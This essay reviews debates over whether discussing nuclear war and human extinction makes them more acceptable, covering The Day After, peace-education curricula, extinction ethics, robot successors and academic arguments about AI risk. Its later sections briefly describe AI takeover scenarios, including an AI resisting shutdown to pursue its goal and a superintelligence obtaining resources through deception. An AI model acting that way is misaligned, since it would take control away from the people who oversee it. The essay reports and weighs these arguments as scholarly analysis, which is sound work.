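*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) offers the critics more support. The researchers surveyed the same people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Respondents became more passive in their feelings about nuclear war, less confident that they could help prevent one, and less desirous of surviving it. Yet they were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

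This combination doesn't fit either side's argument neatly. Falling confidence is a step towards fatalism, but fatalists would not be expected to plan to campaign. People also don't always do what they intend, and what they went on to do here was modest. According to Fiske, they rang a toll-free antinuclear number and contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mainly for information, but did not send a flood of letters to Congress or the White House. She also concluded from the early studies that the film had essentially no effect on people's confidence in their own political influence, so the decline that Schofield and Pavelchak report is not settled.

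The weaker desire to survive probably isn't evidence of a "death culture", though it sounds more like one than the other findings do. Someone who has just watched people die slowly of radiation sickness may well hope to be killed at once in a nuclear war, and hate the prospect of war more than ever. Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, tested attitudes to war itself. He gave questionnaires to 63 undergraduates before and after the film, and to 316 students who hadn't seen it. He had predicted that fear without a remedy would weaken viewers' intention to stop nuclear war. Viewers instead became more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. Steyaert suggests that the publicity made non-viewers think about nuclear war too, but that they imagined something milder than the film showed. Most other studies of the film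 found nothing similar, so the contrast is weak evidence.

### The dispute over *Choices*

The argument about teaching became much nastier than the one about the film, partly because children could not opt out of a lesson as adults could switch off the film. The National Education Association's *Choices* (1983) was a set of ten lessons for junior high school pupils, aged about 12 to 15. The association, the largest American teachers' union, produced it with the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group. In July 1983 Reagan, speaking to a rival union, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), attacked curriculum guides that he said seemed meant to frighten and "brainwash" schoolchildren. Time's *How to Anger the President* identified *Choices* as one of the two guides he had in mind. The AFT agreed with him at least in part, and an AFT resolution criticised the association for promoting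 material that others had called seriously biased.

Commentary's *The Scandal of Peace Education* makes the fullest case against the unit. It goes through the lessons one by one and argues that adults were passing their fears on to children and then presenting the lessons as a treatment for those fears. Pupils began with a picture of a mushroom cloud and a child's account of Hiroshima, then discussed their feelings in small groups. Later they could draw circles on a map of their own city to see what a one-megaton bomb would do at each distance. The teacher's notes advised teachers to admit their own fears about nuclear war so that pupils would admit theirs.

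Two other critics, Joseph Adelson and Chester Finn, had made the same charge in "Terrorizing Children", published in *Commentary* in 1985. Perhaps the most affecting evidence is in *Indoctrinating Children with Fear and Pacifism*, a column on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly. It quotes letters from children aged 10 to 12 whose teachers had assigned *Warday*, a novel about life after a nuclear attack. One wrote, "I pray I am lucky and die." The letters deserve to be taken seriously, but a campaigner chose them, and we can't tell from them how frightened the children were before they read the book.

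Defenders said that children were afraid of nuclear war before schools taught them about it. In his introduction to *Choices*, the Harvard psychiatrist John Mack wrote that even very young children were telling adults they were afraid of dying in a nuclear war, and that schools had said nothing in response. In September 1983 children told a congressional committee about such fears. Education Week (1983) reports that Republican members objected to the hearing, and that one complained about educational comic books "guaranteed to keep your children awake at night". John Vasconcellos, a California lawmaker, later argued that schools had a duty to help children confront these fears, and Education Week (1986) describes a state report that recommended a curriculum on the nuclear age.

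Surveys in Canada suggest that children feared nuclear war before schools taught them about it, as the defenders said. More than 700 pupils in Burnaby, British Columbia, answered questions about nuclear war for a 1984 study. Three-quarters had learned little or nothing about it at school, yet 88% of the younger ones were frightened by it at least sometimes. Most had first heard about nuclear weapons from television and other media. Lessons can't have caused a fear that was already there, but they could have made it worse.

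The complaint about bias is stronger. In one exercise pupils saw a "national budget" in which defence took nine tokens out of twenty, or 45%. *Commentary* puts the real share of the federal budget in those years at 26% to 29%. The article also notes that a fact sheet listed Soviet losses in war but left out the people the Soviet state had killed. An essay in Education Week (1983) had sensibly recommended that such courses wait until the last two years of high school and treat every point of view fairly. *Choices* seems to have failed on both counts. That is a good objection to one set of lessons, and a teacher could answer it with better material.

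Supporters of nuclear education tended to answer the charge of bias by describing their intentions. The head of Educators for Social Responsibility, a teachers' group, said in the Los Angeles Times (1985) that the group's job was to make the subject "into an open discussion". A few researchers measured whether pupils came out better informed or merely more frightened.

### What the lessons did to pupils

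The most informative study is Dawn Schell's *Nuclear Issues and Student Anxiety* (1986), which followed seventh-graders in Burnaby through ten 40-minute lessons on conflict, the Soviet Union, nuclear weapons and what pupils could do for peace. The lessons came from a Canadian course, not *Choices*. Schell compared 67 of these pupils with 71 from similar classes that didn't take the lessons.

Both groups started with the same average score, 9.76, on a scale of how far they believed they could help to prevent nuclear war. Among the pupils who took the lessons it rose to 11.12, and among the others it fell to 8.90. The taught pupils also learned more, as one would hope. Their general anxiety rose slightly but stayed well within the normal range. Their answers about war changed more:

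| Share of pupils who named | Taught: before | Taught: after | Not taught: before | Not taught: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War among their three greatest fears | 63% | 81% | 57% | 59% |
| Peace among their three greatest hopes | 44% | 60% | 31% | 24% |

So Adelson and Finn were partly right that lessons like these can make children more afraid of war. But the same children became more confident that they could do something about it, which is hard to reconcile with despair. A researcher found a similar pattern among more than 3,000 American students during the Berlin and Cuban crises of 1961 and 1962. The better-informed students were both more frightened and more optimistic about peace.

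Dawn Schell found less comforting results among university students who took a 13-week evening course on the psychology of nuclear war. The share who felt fear or anxiety about nuclear war at least once or twice a week rose from 8% to 53%, while by the end nobody in a comparison class felt it that often. The students did not become more confident that they could prevent a war, nor did they clearly do more to prevent one. Schell suggests that they got information from the course but did not learn how to change things, whereas the children's lessons had included actions they could take. That could explain the difference, but the groups also differed in age and much else. Only 32 students from the course answered the final questionnaire, and Schell had complete answers from just 19 of them.

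The children's results might have been worse if the course had been compulsory. Teachers volunteered for the project, and three classes dropped out because parents objected, so the remaining pupils came from families that were fairly comfortable with the lessons.

Dawn Schell also describes two American studies without comparison groups. In one, 72 high-school students attended a day-long workshop prompted by *The Day After*. They learned more facts, and most could discuss nuclear war without becoming much more anxious, though some could not. The other study, which bears more directly on whether discussion makes mass death acceptable, surveyed 1,355 people who heard a doctor explain the medical effects of nuclear war. Beforehand, about 10% thought some causes were worth fighting a nuclear war for, and 46% of that group had changed their minds by the end. That is only roughly 60 people, who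 answered straight after a persuasive talk, and the figure doesn't subtract anyone who moved the other way. This limited evidence suggests that looking closely at the victims made nuclear war less acceptable. That fits Cohn's argument, since she objected to people discussing nuclear war without looking at its victims.

### Did the debate cause any of this?

Questionnaires can measure what a film or a course did over a few weeks. The effect of forty years of debate on a society is much harder to measure, because the debate and the danger grew together. According to survey data in a University of Chicago thesis by Powell, Americans' sense that nuclear war was near reached its peak in 1982, the year before *The Day After*. Jonathan Schell's book also came out in 1982, when the campaign for a nuclear freeze was at its height. These warnings may have raised the fear, or the arms race may have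 produced both.

Reagan's reaction to the film shows how little a single case can prove. Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the events of autumn 1983, including Reagan's private viewing of the film, led to a "stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy towards the Soviet Union. Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed". But in the fuller entry, quoted in Mental Floss, he added that the United States must do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war". He already believed in deterrence, and the film seems to have confirmed that belief. Other things also frightened him that autumn, and his later arms agreements needed a willing Soviet leader.

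Two facts often used to judge the nuclear debate don't show whether debate or teaching had any effect. A defender can point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but deterrence, luck and cautious leaders could explain that. A critic can point out that the superpowers built tens of thousands of warheads during the debate, which military rivalry could explain.

To separate these causes, we would need a nuclear-armed world where people had kept quiet. The closest example is the Soviet Union, which controlled what people could publish and also never used its nuclear weapons in war. But even there the silence was incomplete. WordDisk's *On Thermonuclear War* notes that Kahn's book found many readers on both sides of the Iron Curtain, and researchers who questioned Soviet children found that they too worried about nuclear war.

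## Does asking whether extinction would be bad make it more acceptable?

Kahn's critics disliked hearing him compare 20 million deaths with 160 million. Some philosophers go further and ask whether human extinction would be bad. *‘Humanity’*, a philosophy paper about that word, observes that many writers assume it would be and move straight to preventing it, while others try to work out whether it would be bad, and why. Merely asking can look like a step towards accepting extinction, just as a government that asked whether torture is ever justified would alarm people before it gave any answer.

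### Robots for an uninhabitable Earth

The worry comes up most directly in the exchange about robot successors. Lavazza and Vilaça first claim that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value", so their extinction would be a great loss. They then imagine a slow disaster in which climate change is irreversible or incurable viruses keep spreading, and people cannot move to another planet. They would use the remaining time to build their robots.

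They borrow the idea from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother wants a robot to study her sick daughter closely enough to take the girl's place if she dies. Each robot would learn one person's knowledge, voice, tastes and habits. They accept that the robots, which would probably not be conscious, would preserve only part of the value. But the robots could look after human knowledge and treat one another well. They might also restart biological life from chemicals and speed up its evolution towards conscious beings.

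Nobody could build billions of these robots, so someone would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to favour the young or people with more life experience, and whether to leave out criminals. They would give the decision to a machine-learning algorithm, partly because humanity would never agree and partly because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. They suggest that algorithms might also help societies today overcome disagreements about problems such as climate change. This doesn't follow very well, because voters can reverse a bad climate policy.

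### What would the robots be worth?

In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) objected to accepting extinction too quickly, partly because the effort put into robot successors could go into preventing the disaster instead, including one caused by AI. Lavazza and Vilaça had suggested that a network of these robots might be able to stop a rogue superintelligence. Erler pointed out that anyone with such a network would already have a safe and very powerful AI, and could use it to save the humans.

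The comparison with an insurance policy also came from Erler, who offered it as a reply on Lavazza and Vilaça's behalf. He argued that refusing to think about a fallback may be irresponsible, because nobody can be sure that prevention will work. Lavazza and Vilaça agreed, and added that people could use AI for both purposes at once.

Comparing the plan to insurance makes it look slightly better than it is. Insurance normally pays out to the people who bought it or to someone they care about, and here all of those people would be dead. Building the robots while also trying to prevent extinction means splitting a budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of extinction is 10% and that a world of robots would be worth a hundredth as much as humanity's survival. The robots are then worth building only if diverting effort from prevention raises the risk of extinction by less than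 about 0.1 percentage points. If the robots are worth nothing, diverting any effort to them is unjustified.

Erler doubts that unconscious robots would be worth much. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, aware of nothing, even if we became superb at chess or finished an ambitious novel that nobody would ever consciously read. He thinks a planet of unconscious robots would be lacking in the same way. The case for successors would be much stronger if they could have experiences.

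Glannon, who shared these doubts about the robots' value, also asked whether successors with no "freedom to fall" would be superior to fallible humans. Lavazza and Vilaça replied that the robots would not be infallible. Even without feelings, the robots could bear witness to what humans had done and might eventually bring consciousness back. Lavazza and Vilaça conceded that machine learning could not guarantee successors much better than us. In their answer, much of the robots' worth depends on bringing consciousness back, which may fail, so a low figure like the one above seems about right.

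Nobody in this exchange argued that extinction would be fine. If anything, the discussion made extinction look worse than the original article had, because Erler and Glannon gave reasons to think that less of value would survive it.

Still, two passages in that article support Erler's complaint more than the replies suggest. Lavazza and Vilaça mostly reserve their robots for a disaster that nobody can stop, but at one point they call it wise to begin a "replacement/replication strategy" when the risk of extinction becomes very high, even though prevention might still work then. They also consider an AI that kills everyone, and suggest that this "super-successor" would at least contain "much of what humans have been and done". Erler answers that such an AI would more likely be an unconscious system pursuing a badly specified goal, perhaps giving everybody cancer to find a cure faster. A reader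 could fairly think that Lavazza and Vilaça were taking comfort in the AI that caused the extinction, so the death culture charge has some merit here.

### Going Extinct and Being Extinct

People who disagree about successors often disagree about what makes extinction bad. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process of dying out, from Being Extinct, the state in which no people exist. The difference resembles the one between dying and being dead. Someone might fear a painful death but not mind no longer existing, or might dread both.

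Kellis and Torres sort the possible answers into three positions:

- **Equivalence views** hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process that brings it about. If everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, there would be nothing bad about humanity ending, because nobody would exist to be harmed by its absence.
- **Further-loss views** add whatever would never happen afterwards, such as future happiness, science and art. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held a view of this kind, and he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".
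- **Pro-extinctionist views** count the empty world afterwards as an improvement, however terrible the dying was.

Kellis and Torres illustrate the disagreement between equivalence views and further-loss views by imagining two worlds, one with 11 billion people and one with 10 billion. The same catastrophe kills 10 billion people in each, leaving a billion survivors in the first and none in the second. On equivalence views the two catastrophes are equally bad, while on further-loss views the second is far worse, even though the same number of people died.

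An equivalence view would make people less worried only about peaceful and voluntary extinction. Kellis and Torres are unconvinced that Being Extinct would be bad, but they want health workers to do more to prevent extinction because the likely ways of going extinct would kill billions of people against their will. People can also want their grandchildren to live without believing that the universe would be worse off without humans. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that from an abstract, impersonal perspective it does not matter exactly when humanity disappears, but he thinks that people can reasonably want successors who will remember them and their work.

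### Peace, 99% and 100%

The best-known argument for a further-loss view comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most survey respondents say the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and have descendants for a very long time.

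The three positions can be compared by counting the death of 1% of today's population, about 82 million people, as one unit of badness. This version assumes that the survivors would recover fully:

| Position | From peace to 99% dead | From 99% to everyone dead |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 99 units worse | 1 unit worse |
| Further-loss | 99 units worse | 1 unit worse, plus the lost future |
| Pro-extinctionist | 99 units worse | 1 unit worse, minus the benefit of an empty world |

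The lost future could be enormous. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth if humanity lasted another 10 million years. If each of those missing lives counted as much as a death, the second difference would be about 60,000 times the first. Equivalence theorists can accept this arithmetic but deny that a missing life counts as much as a death, because they think people who never exist have not lost anything.

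Parfit's ranking also depends on how likely the survivors are to recover. Suppose peace would secure the long future, but the 82 million survivors of the first war would have only a 40% chance of rebuilding. The first war would then destroy 60% of the expected future, and killing the survivors would destroy the other 40%. Even a further-loss theorist should say the bigger difference is between peace and the first war. Anyone who thinks civilisation is fragile has reason to fear catastrophes that leave survivors almost as much as extinction.

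Further-loss views do not make extinction more acceptable, but they can make other deaths more acceptable. These views have become influential through longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. Kellis and Torres argue that longtermism puts preventing extinction ahead of preventing billions of painful deaths that don't threaten humanity's survival. As a more everyday example, Torres cites the longtermist Nick Beckstead, who argued that, other things being equal, saving lives in rich countries should take priority over saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are better placed to protect the long-term future.

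This is better evidence for the death culture charge than most of what Lavazza and Vilaça wrote, because a theory that makes the end of humanity look uniquely terrible can make the deaths of billions look minor. Kellis and Torres point out that in practice societies need not choose between reducing existential risk and funding humanitarian causes. The longtermist Toby Ord supports humanitarian causes and also recommends spending 1% of the world's annual output on existential risk, which came to about $1 trillion in 2023. Governments could pay for both, for instance by cutting military spending. Even with enough money for both, longtermists would still have to decide what to do when the two goals conflict.

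### People who would prefer an empty world

Pro-extinctionists do find the end of humanity attractive, which is part of the death culture charge, but most of them want it to happen without mass death. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence always harms the person who is born, and that humanity should therefore die out by having no more children. He calls this a "dying-extinction" and rejects a "killing-extinction". The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmental group, has the motto "May we live long and die out".

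A few people have dropped the rule against killing. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* describes efilists, who want all sentient life to end so that suffering ends with it. One of their leading advocates would accept "any means necessary", however cruel. There are perhaps only a few hundred efilists, but they show how the theory can go wrong. If an empty world is better by more than 100 units, the table ranks a war that kills everyone above peace, and only a separate moral rule against murder would forbid the war. Benatar has such a rule, but someone who learns the argument from a video might not.

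It can also be hard to tell whether a writer wants humanity to go extinct. The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back* reviews a book by the critic Adam Kirsch about writers who would welcome humanity's disappearance for the sake of nature. The review finds it unclear whether all of them hope for literal extinction, since some may want only the collapse of present-day civilisation.

Critics would be mistaken to infer that people want an outcome because they discuss it calmly or plan for it. People write wills without wanting to die. Those who analyze extinction examine how bad it would be and why, those who make fallback plans work out what to do if prevention fails, and advocates treat extinction as something to bring about. One way to tell these groups apart is to ask what a writer would do if the extinction in question were easy to prevent. Lavazza and Vilaça would prevent it. Benatar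 would stop a massacre but would not try to persuade a childless world to start having babies.

In a 2017 paper, "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", Derek Shiller argued that if people could create artificial beings with better lives than ours, humanity should engineer its own extinction to make room for them. This is advocacy, and it is accurate to call it pro-extinctionist.

### Replacement under the name of survival

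Torres believes that views like Shiller's are common in the technology industry, where people may not recognise them as favouring extinction. Torres explains that many futurists use "humanity" to mean our species and any successors, even entirely digital ones, though some require the successors to have a moral status comparable to ours. On this definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without "human extinction" happening. A technologist could therefore oppose "extinction" while being indifferent to our species' survival, or even wanting AI to replace it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* accuses Silicon Valley billionaires of deliberately muddling the public conversation.

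The point about definitions is right. Two people could sign the same statement against extinction and want opposite futures, and a company's promise to protect "humanity" can be ambiguous in the same way. But using the broad definition doesn't show that someone wants our species replaced, just as counting unborn great-grandchildren as family doesn't show that someone wants to die to make room for them.

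Torres's evidence for how widespread the wish is could be stronger. Torres quotes the claim that replacing our species would be "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The quotation comes from *Life 3.0*, where the physicist Max Tegmark was summarising a view he associated with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Shiller himself argues for replacement, but he is a philosopher and was not setting any company's policy. It would be more informative to ask technologists directly whether they would object if AI replaced every human being without anyone being killed.

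Lavazza and Vilaça at least avoid the euphemism, because they call the end of our species extinction even when robots follow it. Erler discusses a "benign" extinction, in which humanity disappears but every individual lives on as a posthuman. Nobody dies in this scenario, whereas the "clean bomb" that bothered Cohn kills people, even though the two terms may sound alike.

### The quarrel over "digital eugenics"

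The next dispute was over Torres's own labels. Torres called the robot proposal "digital eugenics" in a footnote to a 2025 article on AI and extinction, and Vilaça complained that using the word makes opponents look bad without answering their arguments. He quoted Torres as saying elsewhere that digital eugenicists "want to do away with biology altogether", which he and Lavazza had never proposed.

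By that definition Vilaça is right, since the robots in the article are supposed to bring biological life back if they can. The older meaning of eugenics, choosing whose traits deserve to be passed on, fits the article better. Lavazza and Vilaça ask whether to exclude criminals, and they hope for a society "cleansed as far as possible of its current flaws". They also think their robots could be morally better than people. None of this makes them advocates of extinction, but it explains why someone might use the word "eugenics".

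Vilaça also complained that Torres groups very different movements together and attributes the views of some members to all of them. This is a good objection to the claim about technologists, because a longtermist who wants people to survive should not be blamed for the views of one who doesn't. His challenge to Torres's statement that bioethicists had neglected the subject is less convincing. He cited two Google Scholar searches on superintelligence and theoretical frameworks that returned 259 and 174 results, but a list of search results does not show that anybody had answered Torres's question. He added that Torres may have fallen for a charismatic threat, the worry he had raised with Agar. Vilaça's seems to be the only commentary on the 2025 article, and Torres has apparently not replied to it.

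Torres could easily be treated the same way. In another footnote to that article, Torres denies being a pro-extinctionist but admits to being "somewhat sympathetic" to the main arguments for the view. A hostile reader could quote those two words and claim that Torres wants humanity to end. That would be unfair, because Torres argues for preventing catastrophes and opposes replacing people with machines. Torres's position is also weak evidence against the idea that studying these arguments leads people to welcome extinction, though we can't infer much about other readers from one philosopher.

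Torres does think that the public is getting used to the idea of replacement. In a July 2026 essay, summarised on The Nation's *Émile Torres* page, Torres warns that many of us are "growing inured" to the push to digitise the world, humanity included. But Torres links this to AI's spread throughout daily life. That spread could accustom people to the idea even if no philosopher had ever asked whether extinction would be bad.

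## What does it mean to call the debate education?

Torres still wants more people to study extinction, and argues that health professionals in particular should understand its ethics. Medicine may affect whether our species survives this century. A doctor who has never encountered longtermist reasoning will also find it hard to answer a funder who uses it to justify cutting treatment in poor countries.

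Some of the field's critics support the education argument, as do some of its members, but they use the term for at least four separate arguments. A person can accept any one of these while rejecting the others.

### Four reasons to study extinction

Some scientists believe people have a right to know what might kill them. More than 11,000 signed a climate statement, quoted in *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change*, that declares "a moral obligation to clearly warn humanity of any catastrophic threat". *Reply to Bhowmik et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares such warnings to medicine, where people expect a full diagnosis. A patient may want the diagnosis even if nobody can treat the disease, so this argument would hold even if warnings changed nothing. But a patient may also decline to hear it, and a good doctor says how certain the diagnosis is. The right to know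 therefore supports publishing risk assessments, including experts' disagreements about them, much more than it supports reminding everyone about extinction every day.

Others think the subject teaches people to reason when they don't know the odds. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, wants the public to learn that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He thinks this rule needs a slogan like "correlation is not causation", which he says every science journalist knows. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could damage its seals. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real figure at about 1 in 100.

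Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI. Even that limit is generous, because a 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, compared with 0.07 for a 1 in 100 chance of losing a crew of seven.

The obvious objection is that anyone could use this rule to block anything by describing a large enough disaster, a problem philosophers call "Pascal's mugging". Price correctly replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny, but this makes his argument depend on where those numbers come from.

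Studying extinction to check the numbers appeals even to people who doubt the warnings. Claims about the end of humanity already influence laws and large amounts of money, so somebody should find out what assumptions they rest on. Cremer and Kemp hold this view, and Bareis and colleagues put it into practice in their review.

The remaining argument is that governments need to know the worst that could happen in order to plan for it. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about climate change. Unlike the argument from the right to know, this one would be weak if governments made no better decisions after learning about the worst cases.

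### Checking the assumptions about AI

Bareis and colleagues looked for the assumptions behind academic warnings about AI. In September 2024 they searched two large journal databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for papers that combined AI with phrases such as "human extinction", and for papers about "rogue AI". They removed 45 duplicates from the 233 results, then excluded 78 papers based on their abstracts and 29 more after reading them in full. At least two of the three researchers read each of the remaining 81.

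They found that many of these papers treat intelligence as a contest between people and machines, and see wins at games such as chess and Go as signs of general ability. A considerable share describe dangerous AI as conscious or self-aware, and assume that better algorithms will eventually make it so. Many also give suspiciously exact numbers. Two philosophers, for instance, speculate that building AI agents out of language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Almost none discuss what AI depends on, such as chips, server farms, investors and a favourable political climate.

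The missing material matters most because it affects estimates of how fast things could go wrong. People might have days to react if an AI can make itself much smarter just by rewriting its own code, but they would have years if each improvement requires a new chip factory. A paper that ignores the factories assumes an answer to one of the main questions in the debate.

The assumption about consciousness matters less than the review suggests. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual argument for danger, which doesn't mention consciousness. The argument is that people will struggle to specify what they want from an AI, and that an AI pursuing almost any goal will have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. A chess program can protect its king without having feelings. So a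 reader could accept everything Bareis and colleagues write about consciousness and still be just as worried about AI.

They offer readers a checklist of questions, including whether a paper treats AI's progress as inevitable, whether it mentions who owns the infrastructure, and whether its authors gain from drawing attention to AI. They also want calmer language and more attention to how companies and governments build and use AI now. The questions are good, but nearly all of them test claims that AI is dangerous. A fair checklist would also cover whether someone who plays down the danger owns shares in an AI company.

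The review contains a mistake of the kind it warns about. It says that Marc Andreessen's ties to the American vice-president, JD Vance, helped bring concern about existential risk to the centre of US policy. But Andreessen's manifesto names "existential risk" as part of a campaign against life, so any influence he has had probably weakened that concern.

Swoboda and colleagues noticed that critics of AI existential risk mostly write in newspapers and blogs, without spelling out their premises, so they rebuilt three of the critics' popular arguments and tested each step.

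The first is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does today. As they reconstruct the argument, such talk raises investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to steer the conversation towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future. They ask whether each of these has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains this better. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

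They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. That conclusion is fair for the argument as they state it, but their evidence shows only that governments didn't neglect present harms altogether. Nobody knows how many more bills on present harms there would have been if extinction had never come up. Bareis and colleagues make the opposite mistake when they write that spending resources on one possible future "inevitably" takes them from something else. A new donor could fund work on both, and a longer parliamentary session could make time for both.

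Another popular argument is that AI would be dangerous only because of human weaknesses such as carelessness, greed and malice, so societies should work on those and not on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues reply that if "weakness" covers every bad decision anyone might make about AI, the claim is true but useless. To make it more specific, people have to work out which weaknesses could lead to disaster, which requires studying the disasters.

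The third argument is that humanity will have many chances to stop. Steven Pinker's version is "don't build one". The AI researcher Blake Richards and others argue that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips until the whole economy was automated, which they say is a long way off. Swoboda and colleagues accept that decisions made before anyone builds a superintelligence could prevent disaster. They doubt that later decisions would, because a superintelligence is by definition far better than people at planning and persuasion, and could probably get whatever it needed through trade or deception.

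This reply is too hasty. Being very persuasive doesn't produce electricity, and a definition can't settle how soon machines could run power stations and chip factories without people. That depends on engineering and economics, and Bareis and colleagues found almost nobody discussing it. Together, the two papers suggest that the popular objections to AI risk are weaker than they look and that the academic case for it has a large gap. Students who read only one of them would learn about only half of the problem.

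Neither paper settles the case for its side. The review by Bareis and colleagues covered only journals in two databases, though much of the case for AI risk appears in books, reports and blogs. Risto Uuk, one of the other paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development. By the review's checklist, readers should know about this affiliation, although it doesn't make the paper's reasoning any worse.

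### Worst cases for governments

The case for showing governments the worst is easiest to judge in climate research, where people have already argued it in detail. Kemp and colleagues complained in 2022 that researchers were neglecting extreme warming. Studies focused on warming of 1.5°C and 2°C, partly because those are the Paris Agreement's targets and partly because scientists don't like to sound alarmist. Of 2,143 papers on climate and health published between 1985 and 2013, only 189 discussed the more extreme effects. Yet Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C, well above the best estimate of 3°C. They asked the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science, for a special report on catastrophic climate change.

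Their argument depends on "deep uncertainty", in which nobody knows the probabilities of the outcomes or the chain of causes leading to them, and perhaps not even the full range of what could happen. One way to choose under such conditions is the minimax rule, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes.

Kemp and colleagues discuss a case where this could change a decision. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but temperatures would rise quickly if the spraying stopped. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world will probably warm by 3°C and at worst by 5°C. Spraying would reduce the likely warming to 2°C, but a war that stopped the flights could push it to 6°C. A government that looked only at the likely outcome would spray, and one that used the minimax rule would not. The minimax rule isn't obviously right, since it ignores how unlikely the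 war may be. But a government that had never studied the worst case wouldn't know that spraying carried this risk.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophes but denied that researchers were neglecting them. The two highest-emission scenarios, which many experts consider implausible, made up roughly half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on climate impacts. They argued that *Climate Endgame* also relied on an implausible scenario, in which the world has no climate policy and still burns huge amounts of coal in 2100. They thought a more realistic high-end scenario would bring 2.1°C to 3.5°C of warming, with most countries still more than twice as rich per person as they are now. They warned that governments have used apocalyptic forecasts to justify coercion.

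In their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues conceded that emissions that high appear unlikely. But they argued that the planet could still get that hot if it responds more strongly than expected, and that milder warming could also end in catastrophe if societies are fragile. To illustrate, they divided the danger into five layers: emissions, the planet's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. They calculated that if each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is still 5%.

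The arithmetic is right (0.99 multiplied by itself five times is about 0.95), but it assumes that a failure in any single layer would cause a catastrophe. If all five had to fail together, and each failed independently, the chance would be one in 10 billion. The real chance is presumably somewhere in between, because a fragile society can survive a mild drought and a strong one might not survive 6°C of warming. The exercise shows why researchers need to know how the layers combine, but the 5% isn't an estimate of the actual risk.

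Burgess and colleagues were right about the emissions scenario, which affects one of the most striking claims in Kemp and colleagues' paper, that about 2 billion people could be living in extreme heat by 2070. But Kemp and colleagues have the stronger argument about planning. A government building a sea wall wants to know how high a flood is likely to be and how high it would have to be to go over the wall, and it can use both figures as long as nobody confuses them.

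Britain's government already plans like this. The 2025 edition of its National Risk Register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each of dozens of dangers, from flooding to a pandemic that kills hundreds of thousands of people, all far short of extinction. In 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 found that officials' earlier planning had relied too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic. They had planned to cope with its effects when they should also have planned to stop it spreading. In effect, they had taken a great many deaths as given, which is close to what critics of extinction debate fear. The inquiry recommended studying a wider range of scenarios and putting more thought into prevention.

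### When "education" means agreement

All four arguments depend on people being free to decide, after learning about extinction risks, that the risks are small. But some advocates seem to expect a particular answer. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort doubts about AI risk by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". They call education the "preferred method" for dealing with one group of sceptics and the "best countermeasure" for another. They also write that the more people learn about the subject, the more seriously they will take it.

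Education is a reasonable response to some of the sceptics Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy discuss. One writer accused AI safety organisations of inventing the danger to make money, and a few facts about those organisations might change that person's mind. But they also recommend education for people who think superintelligence is science fiction, a view many well-informed computer scientists have held. If education is supposed to cure disagreement, then anyone who studies the arguments and still disagrees must count as inadequately educated.

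They also mention a problem with their claim that knowledge brings concern. People who find the basic argument unconvincing tend to stop reading, so most of those who reach the advanced material already accepted the argument. Suppose 1,000 people hear the basic argument and 200 accept it. Of those 200, 100 go on to study the subject in depth, as do 40 of the 800 who rejected it. Even if the extra study changes nobody's mind, 100 of the 140 best-informed people, or 71%, will accept the argument, compared with 20% of everyone who heard it. To find out how study affects people's views, researchers have to follow the same people before and after they study.

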